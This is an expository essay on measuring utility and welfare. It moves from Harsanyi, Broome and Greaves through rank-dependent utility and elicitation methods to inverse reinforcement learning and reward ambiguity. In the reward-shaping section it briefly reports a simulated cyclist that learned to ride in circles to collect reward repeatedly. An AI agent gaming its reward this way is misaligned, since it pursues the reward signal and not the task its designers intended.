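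Bernoulli's hypothesis, as Broome calls it, is that the best prospect for a person is the one with the greatest expected good. If the hypothesis is true, *w* in the example cannot be her good, since an even chance of 16 or 0 would then be as good for her as a sure 8. *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (Broome 1992) tries to justify the hypothesis by applying Harsanyi's reasoning about the people in a society to the times in a life. If this works, one scale can be used to weigh gains across chances, people and times, which is a better reason to call it the scale of good than its usefulness for gambles alone.

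Broome also doubts that we can quantify welfare without gambles. "I doubt we have a clear intuitive concept of good that is quantitative", he wrote in 2008, in a passage that Greaves quotes. This seems too strong, because people do compare the sizes of gains. Greaves's example is that 100 dollars improves a person's welfare more when she is very poor than when she is comfortably off. But such platitudes do little to narrow down the possible scales of welfare. If vNM utility is the fourth root of a person's money, its square is the square root of her money, and on both scales the 100 dollars adds more when she is poor.

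In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) accepts that Broome and Mathias Risse, in a related reply, had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. But he denies that this gives Harsanyi's conclusion the normative support it needs.

A critic who says that vNM utility may differ from welfare owes some account of what welfare is measured by instead. Greaves knows of only three attempts that don't start from gambles:

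- If welfare is happiness, we could count the distinct levels of happiness between two states. This works only if there are finitely many levels between any two.
- Happiness might depend on some physical quantity, such as how often certain neurons fire, and we could use that quantity as the scale.
- If health, housing, education and so on contributed separately to how good a life is, the function that adds up their contributions would be unique up to its zero and unit, as vNM utility is. Greaves finds the separateness implausible.

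Even if we could count levels of happiness, the count might be a poor measure of what matters. There could be a hundred levels between two states of contentment and only ten between misery and relief, but few people would conclude that the first improvement is ten times as important. The vNM scale has an advantage because we derive it from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which gains, so it must reflect, in some way, how important the gains are. Greaves credits this point to William Vickrey's work of 1945.

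Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by assuming that welfare has its own scale. If a planner already ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, however he measures it, and accepts Harsanyi's three assumptions about gambles, he must also rank sure outcomes by total vNM utility. The two totals can agree on every comparison only if vNM utility rises in a straight line with welfare. This rules out the squared scale, because it puts (16,0) above (4,4) on one total and level with it on the other. The argument closes the gap that Sen found, but only for someone who was already adding up welfare. Greaves objects that it also assumes a definite scale of welfare, without which the extra symbols have no interpretation.

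### Twice as big

In her own defence of Harsanyi, Greaves imagines a team moving cube-shaped packages through doorways. One of them asks whether a package that is twice as big needs a doorway that is twice as wide. Everyone knows how the packages rank by size, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side, twice the face area or twice the volume, and the way people use the phrase doesn't settle which. The answer is yes on the first meaning and no on the other two.

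Greaves suggests that "welfare" was like this before the 1940s, in that its ordinary use left open which of several scales it referred to. Harsanyi then picked one, as a sensible member of the team would. His choice contradicts nothing that was already clearly true of welfare, so he neither made a doubtful assumption nor changed the subject. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar point in 1944 when they compared utility with temperature, which was only an ordering of hotter and colder until thermometry gave it a scale.

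This defence fails if "welfare" already referred to a scale that differs from vNM utility. Greaves thinks that unlikely, but calls her case preliminary because it depends on an unfinished theory of how words get their meanings. If she is right, Sen and Weymark asked for a proof that nobody could give.

Her example also shows why agreeing on a definition may not be enough. Even if the team agrees to use "big" for volume, side length is still the right measure for planning a route, because a package fits through the door only if its side is short enough. Similarly, the vNM scale is right by construction for choosing between gambles on someone's behalf. Whether it is also right for weighing one person's gain against another's loss is an ethical question, and choosing a meaning for "welfare" doesn't answer it.

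Priority to the worse off is an example. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) treats giving priority to people with less welfare, on some independent scale, as an entirely different theory from giving priority to people with less vNM utility. She argues that the intuition behind prioritarianism does not support the second theory. The ranking in the table gives priority to the worse off on the scale of *w* but not on the scale of *u*.

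### Two planners

Suppose two planners agree about every gamble that Dan or Eve would accept, and both want to maximise total welfare. They must choose between two policies, (16,0) and (9,4) on the scale of *w*. The planner who measures welfare by *u* chooses (9,4), because its total is 5 and the total for (16,0) is 4. The planner who measures it by *w* chooses (16,0), because its total is 16 and the total for (9,4) is 13.

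The second planner's policy has a drawback that the first planner's does not, because it can overrule both Dan and Eve. Suppose he must choose between a coin toss over (16,0) and (0,16), and (5,5) for sure. Dan and Eve both prefer the sure 5, since its square root is about 2.24 and the square roots from the toss average 2 for each of them. The planner prefers the toss because its total is 16 rather than 10. If he thinks a planner should never overrule everyone affected, he has a reason to stop adding up *w*. He may instead think that Dan and Eve are too cautious about their own welfare, and that he does better by them on average. He can't decide between these views by observing more of their gambles.

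Samuelson wrote in 1947 that every assumption either restricts our empirical data "or is meaningless". The lecture *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) traces this standard to the logical positivists and calls it harmful in welfare economics. If choices are the only data, the second planner's belief that *w* measures welfare is meaningless by this standard, even though that belief is why he leaves Eve with nothing.

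## Concave utility or weighted probabilities

An agent that values every dollar equally can still prefer a gamble's average payoff to the gamble itself if it gives winning less weight than its probability. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair but weighs the chance of winning as if it were 1/4. An even chance of 100 or nothing is then worth 1/4 of 100, or 25, to it. The gamble is also worth 25 to an agent that weighs the chance at 1/2 and whose utility is the square root of the payoff. An observer who knows only this certainty equivalent can explain it by either a concave utility function or probability weighting.

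Expected utility theory allows only the first explanation. In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) proposed a theory that allows only the second. He thought a person's attitude to risk and her attitude to wealth were different things, which expected utility theory combines in one function. Under expected utility theory, an agent that prefers gamble A to gamble B must also prefer an even chance of playing A or C to an even chance of playing B or C. Yaari replaced this condition with one about mixing payments instead of chances. The mixture averages the payments of two gambles in order, the best with the best and the worst with the worst (Experimental Economics Center, 2006). Utility is then linear in money, and a function of the probabilities represents the agent's whole attitude to risk.

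Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, had already proposed a more general theory that allows an agent both a curved utility function and weighted probabilities. Economists now call it rank-dependent utility. Others questioned the mathematics, and Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, showed that a minor change to the axioms corrected the problem.

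### Why the weights depend on rank

The obvious way to weight probabilities leads to absurd choices. It replaces each probability *p* with some number *w*(*p*), multiplies by the utility of the prize and adds up the results. If *w*(*p*) = *p*² and utility is linear, a sure 100 scores 100, while an even chance of 101 or 100 scores a quarter of 101 plus a quarter of 100, which is 50.25. The agent therefore turns down a gamble that cannot leave it worse off. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Fishburn showed in 1978 that this formula always leads to such choices unless *w* is linear.

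Requiring the weights to add up to one reduces the formula to expected utility. Diecidue and Wakker (2001) prove in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* that if each weight depends only on the prize's own probability, and the weights always sum to one, then *w*(*p*) = *p*.

Quiggin's solution was to apply *w* to the chance of getting a given prize or anything better. List the prizes from best to worst as *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The weight of prize *x*ⱼ is

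*w*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ⱼ) − *w*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ⱼ₋₁),

where *w* rises from 0 to 1, and the value of the gamble is the sum of the utilities multiplied by these weights. The even chance of 101 or 100 now scores 100.25, because the extra 1 has a weight of 1/4.

With *w*(*p*) = *p*² and equal chances of 30, 20 and 10, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. If the 20 becomes a 0, the 10 is no longer the worst prize, and its weight falls from 5/9 to 3/9 although its probability has not changed. Diecidue and Wakker think a pessimist behaves this way, since a pessimist pays most attention to the worst outcome.

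A convex *w*, such as *p*², always produces pessimism of this kind, and a concave *w* produces optimism. According to Diecidue and Wakker, many studies find that *w* is concave for small probabilities and convex for moderate and large ones. A person with such a *w* overweights both a small chance of a jackpot and a small chance of a fire, so she may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Friedman and Savage had explained the same behaviour by a utility function with concave and convex stretches.

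### One prize or nothing

Some gambles pay a single prize *x* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The agent that averages square roots gives such a gamble the value *p*√*x*, the same value it gives a sure sum of *p*²*x*. The agent with linear utility and *w*(*p*) = *p*² also values the gamble the same as a sure *p*²*x*. The two agents therefore have the same certainty equivalent for every *x* and *p*, so they rank all these gambles and all sure sums in the same way. An experimenter who asked only about such choices could not learn which agent has a concave utility function.

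Other descriptions fit as well as these two. When utility is zero at zero, a single-prize gamble has the value *w*(*p*)*u*(*x*). Raising these non-negative values to a positive power does not change their ranking, so raising both *w* and *u* to the same positive power keeps every choice the same. The table shows four descriptions related in this way. The last column gives their certainty equivalents for a gamble with two nonzero prizes, an even chance of 100 or 36.

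| Utility | Weight of probability *p* | Prize *x* or nothing | Even chance of 100 or 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth root of *x* | √*p* | *p*²*x* | 76 |
| √*x* | *p* | *p*²*x* | 64 |
| *x* | *p*² | *p*²*x* | 52 |
| *x*² | *p*⁴ | *p*²*x* | 43 |

Even a convex utility function fits the single-prize gambles if the agent is pessimistic enough.

A single question about a gamble that pays 100 or 36 distinguishes all four agents. The average square root of the payoffs is 8, so the second agent's certainty equivalent is 64. The third agent counts on 36 and adds a quarter of the 64 difference between the payoffs, which makes 52. Raising to a power no longer preserves the ranking because the gamble's value is a sum of two terms, and the power of a sum is not the sum of the powers.

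More gambles of this kind do more than distinguish the four candidates. Within rank-dependent theory, a full ranking of gambles determines the weights and, up to a choice of zero and unit, the utility function. The ranking therefore determines whether the function is concave, as it does in expected utility theory, even though rank-dependent theory allows a more general form.

### Small bets again

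The square-root agent and the linear agent also treat small risks differently. With wealth of 100, the square-root agent would pay about 0.25 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10. The linear agent would pay 5 at any level of wealth, because it gives the loss a weight of 3/4. Halving the bet halves what the linear agent would pay, but cuts what the square-root agent would pay to about a quarter.

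Like the person in Rabin's argument, the linear agent turns down an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 at every level of wealth. Yet it accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining anything above 3,000. An agent with a concave utility of final wealth that always refused the small bet would also refuse the larger one, whatever the prize. Any calibration argument against the linear agent must use more than its refusals at different levels of sure wealth, such as how it treats the small bet when it already holds other risks.

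### The trade-off method

A common way to measure utility is to fix a top prize, say 100, find the sure sum that the agent finds as good as a chance *p* of winning it (the certainty equivalent), and give that sum a utility of *p*. For an agent with linear utility who weights probabilities by *w*(*p*) = *p*², the certainty equivalent is 100*p*². Plotting the results therefore gives an exact square-root curve, even though the agent's utility is linear.

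*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) describes a method that avoids this mistake by comparing gambles with gambles. Using a coin toss, the analyst first finds the sum *x*₁ that makes the agent indifferent between a gamble that pays *x*₁ on heads and 0 on tails and one that pays 100 on heads and 4 on tails. He then replaces the 100 with *x*₁ to find *x*₂, and continues in the same way. The experiment with economics students near Paris used this method for the scale based on gambles.

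Let the weight of heads be π. The first indifference means that

π*u*(*x*₁) + (1 − π)*u*(0) = π*u*(100) + (1 − π)*u*(4),

and rearranging gives

*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(100) = [(1 − π)/π] × [*u*(4) − *u*(0)].

The second indifference gives the same right-hand side for *u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁), so the two steps in utility are equal, and the observer can conclude this without knowing π. If equal steps in utility take larger and larger amounts of money, utility is concave over that range.

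| Agent | Start | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, no weighting | 100 | 144 | 196 | 256 | 44, 52, 60 |
| Linear, *w*(*p*) = *p*² | 100 | 112 | 124 | 136 | 12, 12, 12 |
| Square root, *w*(*p*) = *p*² | 100 | 256 | 484 | 784 | 156, 228, 300 |

Weighting makes every step in the third row larger than in the first, but the shape remains recognizable. The square roots in the third row are 10, 16, 22 and 28, which are still equally spaced.

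Heads must have the same weight throughout. In rank-dependent theory it does, because the heads prize is always better than the tails prize. If the analyst had started below 4, the heads prize would have been worse than the tails prize in some of the gambles, and the cancellation could have failed.

Wakker and Deneffe suggest replacing the coin with an event such as "surgery will succeed", or telling people that they will "probably" get one prize and otherwise the other. The method still works if people understand "probably" differently, as long as each person gives it the same weight every time. It does require a few more questions and more complicated gambles. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake shifts all the later sums.

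A quicker test uses mixtures of gambles. *Risk and Welfare* (Yang 2020) includes a proof, joint with Peter Wakker, that for gambles in which the same event always brings the better prize, utility is concave exactly when mixing two gambles' payments never gives a result worse than the worse gamble. Our two agents are both indifferent between a sure 25 and a gamble that pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails. Averaging the payments gives 62.5 on heads and 12.5 on tails. The linear agent still values this at 25, while the square-root agent values it at about 33.

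The restriction to one ranking matters here too. Both agents are indifferent between receiving 100 only on heads and receiving 100 only on tails, and both much prefer an equal mixture of the two, which is a sure 50. The linear agent prefers this mixture because it removes the risk, so its preference for mixtures across rankings is not evidence about the shape of its utility.

### What the measurements found

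Wakker and Deneffe tried the trade-off method on money and on years of life. In the experiment on years of life, 54 students and medical residents imagined that they had the symptoms of one of two diseases and had to choose immediately between two operations. People were more averse to risk with years of life than with money. But the trade-off sequences showed similar curvature for both, so Wakker and Deneffe attributed the greater risk aversion to larger departures from expected utility. An analyst who relied on certainty equivalents alone would have concluded that extra years lose their value faster than extra money. The choices were hypothetical, however, and it is hard to give choices about survival real consequences in an experiment.

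Abdellaoui (2000), in *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, added a second step to measure the weights. After finding a sequence of sums equally spaced in utility, the experimenter can look for the probability that makes a gamble between the last sum and the first as good as a given sum in between. For the square-root agent in the table, a 1/3 chance of 256, with 100 otherwise, is as good as a sure 144. For the linear agent, a gamble between 136 and 100 is as good as a sure 112 only when the chance of 136 is about 0.58. In both cases, the weight of that chance must be 1/3, because the sum in between is one of three equal steps up from the first sum.

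Abdellaoui did not assume a family of curves for either the utility function or the probability weighting function. Estimated utility was concave for gains and convex for losses. The probability weights were consistent with earlier estimates, with people giving more weight to probabilities of losses than of gains. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) extended this approach to gambles with unknown probabilities and again found concave utility for gains and convex utility for losses, along with substantial loss aversion.

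These results count against the view that probability weighting explains all caution about gains, because utility remained concave after the analysts allowed for weighting. They also count against attributing all caution to the curvature of utility. But the results depend on rank-dependent theory being roughly right about the weights.

Wakker (1994), one of the developers of rank-dependent utility, wrote in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* that the theory had no very convincing empirical support yet. He thought its main weakness was that a prize's weight jumps when the prize changes rank. With *w*(*p*) = *p*² and equal chances of 30, 20 and a third prize, the third prize has a weight of 5/9 when it is 19.99 and 3/9 when it is 20.01. Wakker thought such a sudden change could only approximate how people decide.

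### Comparing the concavity of two agents

Comparing two agents' certainty equivalents shows which has the more concave utility function only if the agents agree about the probabilities. Suppose one agent has square-root utility and thinks rain has a probability of 0.8, while another has linear utility and thinks it has a probability of 0.4. A ticket that pays 100 if it rains is worth 64 to the first and 40 to the second. A ticket that pays 100 if it stays dry is worth 4 to the first and 60 to the second, so neither agent looks consistently more cautious.

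Baillon, Driesen and Wakker (2012) avoid this problem in *Relative concave utility for risk and ambiguity* by using preference midpoints. Suppose that a particular improvement in what the agent gets if it rains exactly makes up for getting β instead of α if it stays dry. If the same improvement also makes up for getting γ instead of β, then β is the preference midpoint between α and γ. Under expected utility, the utility of β is halfway between the utilities of α and γ, whatever probability the agent assigns to rain. The preference midpoint between 100 and 0 is 25 for the square-root agent and 50 for the linear agent.

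Baillon and colleagues prove that an agent's utility is concave exactly when the agent's preference midpoints are never above the ordinary midpoints. They also prove that one agent's utility is more concave than another's, meaning a concave function of it, exactly when the first agent's preference midpoints are never higher than the second's. This holds even if the agents have different beliefs or bet on different events.

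These theorems assume that both agents follow expected utility theory. Baillon and colleagues say that the tool extends easily to other theories if the observer restricts how the prizes rank. This works because, in the algebra of the trade-off method, the weight on rain is constant and cancels out as long as rain always brings the better prize. An observer can then compare an expected utility agent with a rank-dependent one without knowing how the rank-dependent agent weights probabilities.

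They also use the result to argue against describing attitudes to risk by utility alone. Their test involves close attention to sums of money and almost none to probabilities, which seems odd for a test of how someone feels about uncertainty. Expected utility theory implies that it is a complete test of risk aversion, and they see this as a reason to doubt the theory as a description of people, though someone who accepts the theory can still use the test.

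### Probabilities that depend on the prizes

All of these methods require a weight to stay the same when the prizes change. Without that requirement, the equivalence returns in a stronger form, as David Dillenberger, Andrew Postlewaite and Kareen Rozen showed in *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (2017). They take an agent that satisfies Savage's conditions for expected utility, which are supposed to make its probabilities and utility function essentially unique. They prove that the same preferences have a continuum of other expected utility forms, in which the probabilities depend on the prizes at stake.

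For gambles with two prizes, the construction is simple. The agent's certainty equivalent always lies between the two prizes, so some pair of probabilities makes the average payoff equal to it. Take the agent that averages square roots, and describe it as having linear utility. For an even chance of *a* or *b*, with *a* the larger, the probability of *a* must be

(√*a* + 3√*b*) / (4(√*a* + √*b*)).

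This weight on the larger prize is 1/4 for prizes of 100 and 0, about 0.44 for 100 and 36, and about 0.49 for 100 and 81. The agent now seems to value every dollar equally and to grow more pessimistic about a fair coin as the gap between the prizes widens. The observer can also choose a function more concave than the square root, and the agent then seems optimistic. With fourth roots, the agent treats the chance of getting 100 rather than 0 as about 0.71.

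The trade-off method cannot rule out this description. In the first question, the linear version gives heads a probability of 1/3 when the prizes are 100 and 4, and 1/4 when they are 144 and 0. Both gambles then average 36, so the agent is indifferent, as it should be. In the second question, the probability is about 0.32 when the prizes are 144 and 4, and 1/4 when they are 196 and 0, so both gambles average 49. Because the probabilities change with the prizes, they do not cancel out when the two questions are compared.

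No other choice will expose it either, because the observer derived the probabilities from the agent's own certainty equivalents. By contrast, choices can distinguish the rank-dependent agent with linear utility from the square-root agent. The rank-dependent agent's weights depend only on the order of the prizes, so the two agents value a gamble on 100 or 36 differently.

Dillenberger and colleagues used this freedom to explain why many people would rather bet on an urn whose contents they know than on one whose contents they don't. The same utility function can apply to both urns if such a person is more pessimistic about the urn with unknown contents.

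Evidence other than choices might favour one description. If the agent says that heads has a probability of one half whatever the stakes, the shifting probabilities are hard to interpret as its beliefs. An observer can answer that they measure attention rather than belief, but would then have to explain how to detect attention. Diecidue and Wakker begin with weights that may depend on the whole gamble, and warn that weights and utilities have no operational meaning until a further assumption relates the weights in different gambles to each other. They defend rank-dependence as a compromise between covering more behaviour and making specific predictions.

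Wakker has a different reason for preferring some descriptions. He hopes for a single utility function that serves for gambles, sure things and welfare, and thinks it is worth weighting probabilities to get one. He compares utility with mass, which became central to physics only when different ways of measuring it, in different contexts, led to the same quantity. For the same reason, he prefers weighting to theories that transform a riskless value function before averaging, as Alaoui and Penta's pure-risk parameter later did. If such a single function exists, riskless measurements should agree with a curve from the trade-off method. The two agreed statistically in the experiment with economics students near Paris. The comparison of risk with time in Rotterdam and Paris did not show the same agreement, even after allowing for weighting.

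### Risk attitude as a part of rational agency

Probability weighting need not be a mistake, though psychologists usually treat it as one. Diecidue and Wakker distinguish a person who irrationally believes that bad events happen more often from one who decides that bad outcomes deserve more attention than equally likely good ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak builds a theory of rational choice on the second kind of weighting in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

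On Buchak's account, an agent has utilities, which measure how much it values outcomes, and credences, which measure how likely it thinks they are. It also has a risk function, which determines how much a given chance of doing better counts towards the value of a gamble. The formula is the rank-dependent one, with the risk function in place of *w*. The agent with linear utility and *w*(*p*) = *p*² judges the coin's chances correctly. It cares about what it is sure to get, and gives a one-in-two chance of more only a quarter of the weight of a certainty.

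Buchak calls this a sensitivity to global properties of a gamble, such as its minimum and spread, which are not properties of any single outcome. In expected utility theory, these properties can matter to an agent only through the utilities of individual outcomes. Buchak argues that utilities and credences do not determine how an agent should weigh a higher guaranteed minimum against a better chance of a high prize, and that more than one way of weighing them is rational.

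Critics reply that such an agent will not stick to its plans. Suppose our linear agent will get 100 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent can take either a sure 55 or a second toss that yields 100 or 36. Before the first toss, planning to take the 55 is worth 66.25. Planning to take the second toss gives a 3/4 chance of 100 and otherwise 36, which is worth 72, so the agent plans to toss again. But if the first coin lands tails, the second toss is worth only 52, so the agent takes the 55 instead. An expected utility agent never has this problem, because the chance of 100 on heads adds the same amount to the value of both plans.

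The change of mind is a drawback, but it is less clearly irrational. A defender can say that the agent should make the better plan and keep to it, or foresee that it won't keep to that plan and choose accordingly. Someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities should matter will reject the first answer, but Buchak's theory is based on the idea that possibilities matter together.

### Redescribing the outcomes

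Another reply is to accept the agent's choices but deny that they conflict with expected utility theory. In *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can if the outcomes are described more fully. For example, getting 36 after missing a chance of 100 may be worse than getting 36 when nothing more was on offer.

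The linear agent can be redescribed exactly by valuing each prize at face value minus a disappointment, which is the average amount by which a second play of the same gamble would have beaten that prize. In the even gamble on 100 or 36, someone who gets 100 has no disappointment. For someone who gets 36, a second play would do better by 64 half of the time, so the disappointment is 32 and the outcome has a utility of 4. The average of 100 and 4 is 52, which is the linear agent's certainty equivalent under weighting. The rule gives the same answer as weighting for gambles with any number of prizes.

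A few choices can still refute this redescription, because one rule fixes the disappointment in every gamble. Since it appeals to disappointment, we could also test it against Buchak's theory. If the prize went into a bank account that receives many other payments, the person would never learn which prize she got. She should then rank gambles by their average payoffs if only disappointment had held her back, but choose as before if she was weighing the chances themselves.

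The theory becomes empty when the observer may redescribe outcomes without any such rule. He can include the whole gamble in the description of each outcome, so that "36 from an even chance of 100 or 36" never occurs in any other gamble. He can then take any numerical ranking of gambles and use each gamble's number as the utility of all its outcomes. The average of these identical utilities is the gamble's number, so expected utility fits the ranking. It would fit just as well if the agent preferred a sure 5 to a sure 10, or a gamble on 5 or 6 to one on 50 or 60. Utility is also no longer a function of money, so the question of whether that function is concave does not arise.

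In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This limit keeps expected utility theory from fitting every pattern of choice, but only if we have a view about which preferences are rational. If disappointment is a real harm, the two ways of getting 36 are different outcomes. If the person feels nothing when she loses, and cannot say what makes one worse than the other, we have no grounds under Broome's proposal for treating them as different, and her choices count against expected utility theory.

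Buchak and her critics can disagree about all this and still agree about how the agent values money. Both the weighted description and the disappointment rule give the agent a linear utility for the prizes themselves and a certainty equivalent of 25 for an even chance of 100 or nothing.

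## Reward functions inferred from an agent's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives an agent a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen to it. The agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total reward it can on average. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent that already acts well and tries to infer its reward function. If the agent collects coins, the observer can ask whether the reward is concave in coins.

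In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions from which to build agents that do well at a particular task.

A state is the agent's situation at a given moment. The agent's action and chance together determine the next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Ng and Russell described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same total.

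To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell proposed favouring reward functions under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This tie-breaking rule can favour extreme shapes. Suppose an agent takes a sure 40 coins over an even chance of 100 or nothing, and the reward must rise from 0 for no coins to 1 for 100. The expected reward of the sure 40 is higher than the gamble's by 0.13 if the reward follows the square root and by 0.30 if it follows the fourth root. The margin reaches its maximum of 0.5 if 40 coins already earn the full reward of 1, but the agent's choice gives no reason to think that further coins are worthless to it.

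### Reward shaping

Some changes to a reward function never affect which policy is best. The simplest is to multiply all rewards by a positive number. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described another in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The programmer chooses any function Φ of states, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ by action *a* to

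*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and Φ is zero in any state where the task ends. Over the first two steps, the additions sum to γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀) + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)]. The two Φ(*s*₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀) over the whole task. This depends only on where the agent started, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

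Programmers use shaping to encourage progress towards a distant goal, but rewards not based on a potential can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. With a potential and no discounting, the cyclist would lose whatever it had gained by moving towards the goal when it moved back to where it started.

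Shaping can also make a linear reward function look concave. Suppose an agent's reward is the number of coins it receives, with no discounting. Let *y* be the number of coins in its purse and set Φ(*y*) = √*y* − *y*. If the purse starts empty and the agent receives 9 coins and then 7, its rewards are 9 and 7 before shaping, and 3 and 1 after.

| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
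| Receives 9 coins | 9 | 3 |
| Receives 7 more | 7 | 1 |
| Task ends with 16 coins | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

Each payment now adds only the increase in the square root of the purse, but a final settlement makes up the difference. The agent cares only about the average number of coins under either reward function. Its behaviour therefore does not determine the shape of the rewards for individual payments, so an observer studying its attitude to risk has to look at how the total reward varies with coins.

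Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change can alter which policy is optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. In a single known environment, many other changes don't affect the optimal policy. If the only choice is between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing, replacing the square root with the fourth root doesn't change the agent's best action.

### When an ambiguity does no harm

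In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function an observer could not detect from each kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it.

| What the observer knows | Changes the observer cannot detect |
|---|---|
| How often the agent prefers one trajectory to another, when it errs in a known way | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
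| The agent's ranking of gambles over trajectories | The same shaping, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| The policy of an agent that errs in a known way | Any shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |

In every row, the observer also learns nothing about events that cannot happen. The second row repeats the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, with total reward as the utility function.

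The first row shows that mistakes can be informative. Suppose the chance that an agent picks the better of two trajectories depends only on the difference in total reward, according to the formula

*P*(picks 2 over 1) = e^(β*G*₂) / (e^(β*G*₁) + e^(β*G*₂)),

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the totals and β measures how reliable the agent is. If β is 1 and the reward is the square root of coins, the agent picks 4 coins over 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and 9 over 4 equally often, because both differences are 1. If the reward were the number of coins, the differences would be 3 and 5 and the agent would make fewer mistakes in the second choice. An agent that never erred would always choose the larger sum and reveal nothing about the shape. As with just-noticeable differences, though, the inference depends on the assumed link between errors and reward. An observer who lets reliability vary with the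 sums can keep the straight line.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer will use the reward function for. Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for the data to be sufficient. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that a reward function *R* would produce and *g*(*R*) the answer the observer wants. The data are sufficient if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂), which means that every reward function that fits the data must give the same answer.

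For example, an error-free ranking of single sure payments fits a utility function that takes either the square root or the square of the payment. An observer who wants to build a machine that chooses between such payments can use either function. If the machine must also choose between gambles, the two functions can lead to different choices. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons are not, because they reveal only an order.

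Different reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour in one environment but lead to different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose a device pays 100 coins or nothing with equal chance, and the agent's rewards for these results are 10 and 0. An observer who knows only the agent's policy could instead assign 5 to both results, since the average is the same. The agent's alternative is a sure 36 coins, with a reward of 6, so it takes the 36 under either assignment. Now someone adjusts the device to pay out three times in four. Its true average reward rises to 7.5 and the agent should switch to it, but the observer's estimate is still 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the probabilities of an action's results change, rewards that fit the old behaviour can give the action any average. An observer can avoid this by making the further assumption that 100 coins have the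 same reward wherever the agent gets them.

Observing the agent in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward function will carry over to new environments if the transition probabilities in the observed ones are linearly independent. The reward function can remain ambiguous without preventing this transfer.

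Recent work has extended the results on how little behaviour in one environment can show about the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that get a bonus for keeping their actions somewhat random, and allows states and actions to vary continuously. When the starting conditions and the environment's probabilities are fixed, behaviour still determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward for events that never occur. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar result and traces it to both econometrics and machine learning. The ambiguity comes from the model itself, so a better estimation method would not remove it.

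### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from rewards to actions. This assumption is doubtful for people, who forget things, plan badly and make systematic mistakes. An observer therefore has to infer how they plan as well as what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between rewards and actions a planner, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The observer can learn the policy by watching, but many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Any reward function fits any policy if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always follows that policy. Unlike the ambiguities above, this one can remain however many environments the observer sees. The observer who described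 a square-root agent as having squared utility did a milder version of this, since he also changed the rule that turns utilities into choices.

A planner that ignores rewards looks contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by preferring the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then describe three pairs that fit any policy:

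- a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy says and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the policy says and 0 for anything else

Each of these three pairs of planner and reward function needs only a few more lines of code than the policy. No pair can be much shorter than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. So all three are close to the shortest possible, but none is a sensible description of what the person wants.

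Every pair also has a reversed version. An agent that maximises the average square root of its coins makes the same choices as one that minimises the average of minus the square root. The reward function is concave in the first description and convex in the second. Under the second description, the agent would like to have no coins but plans so badly that it always ends up with as many as it can get.

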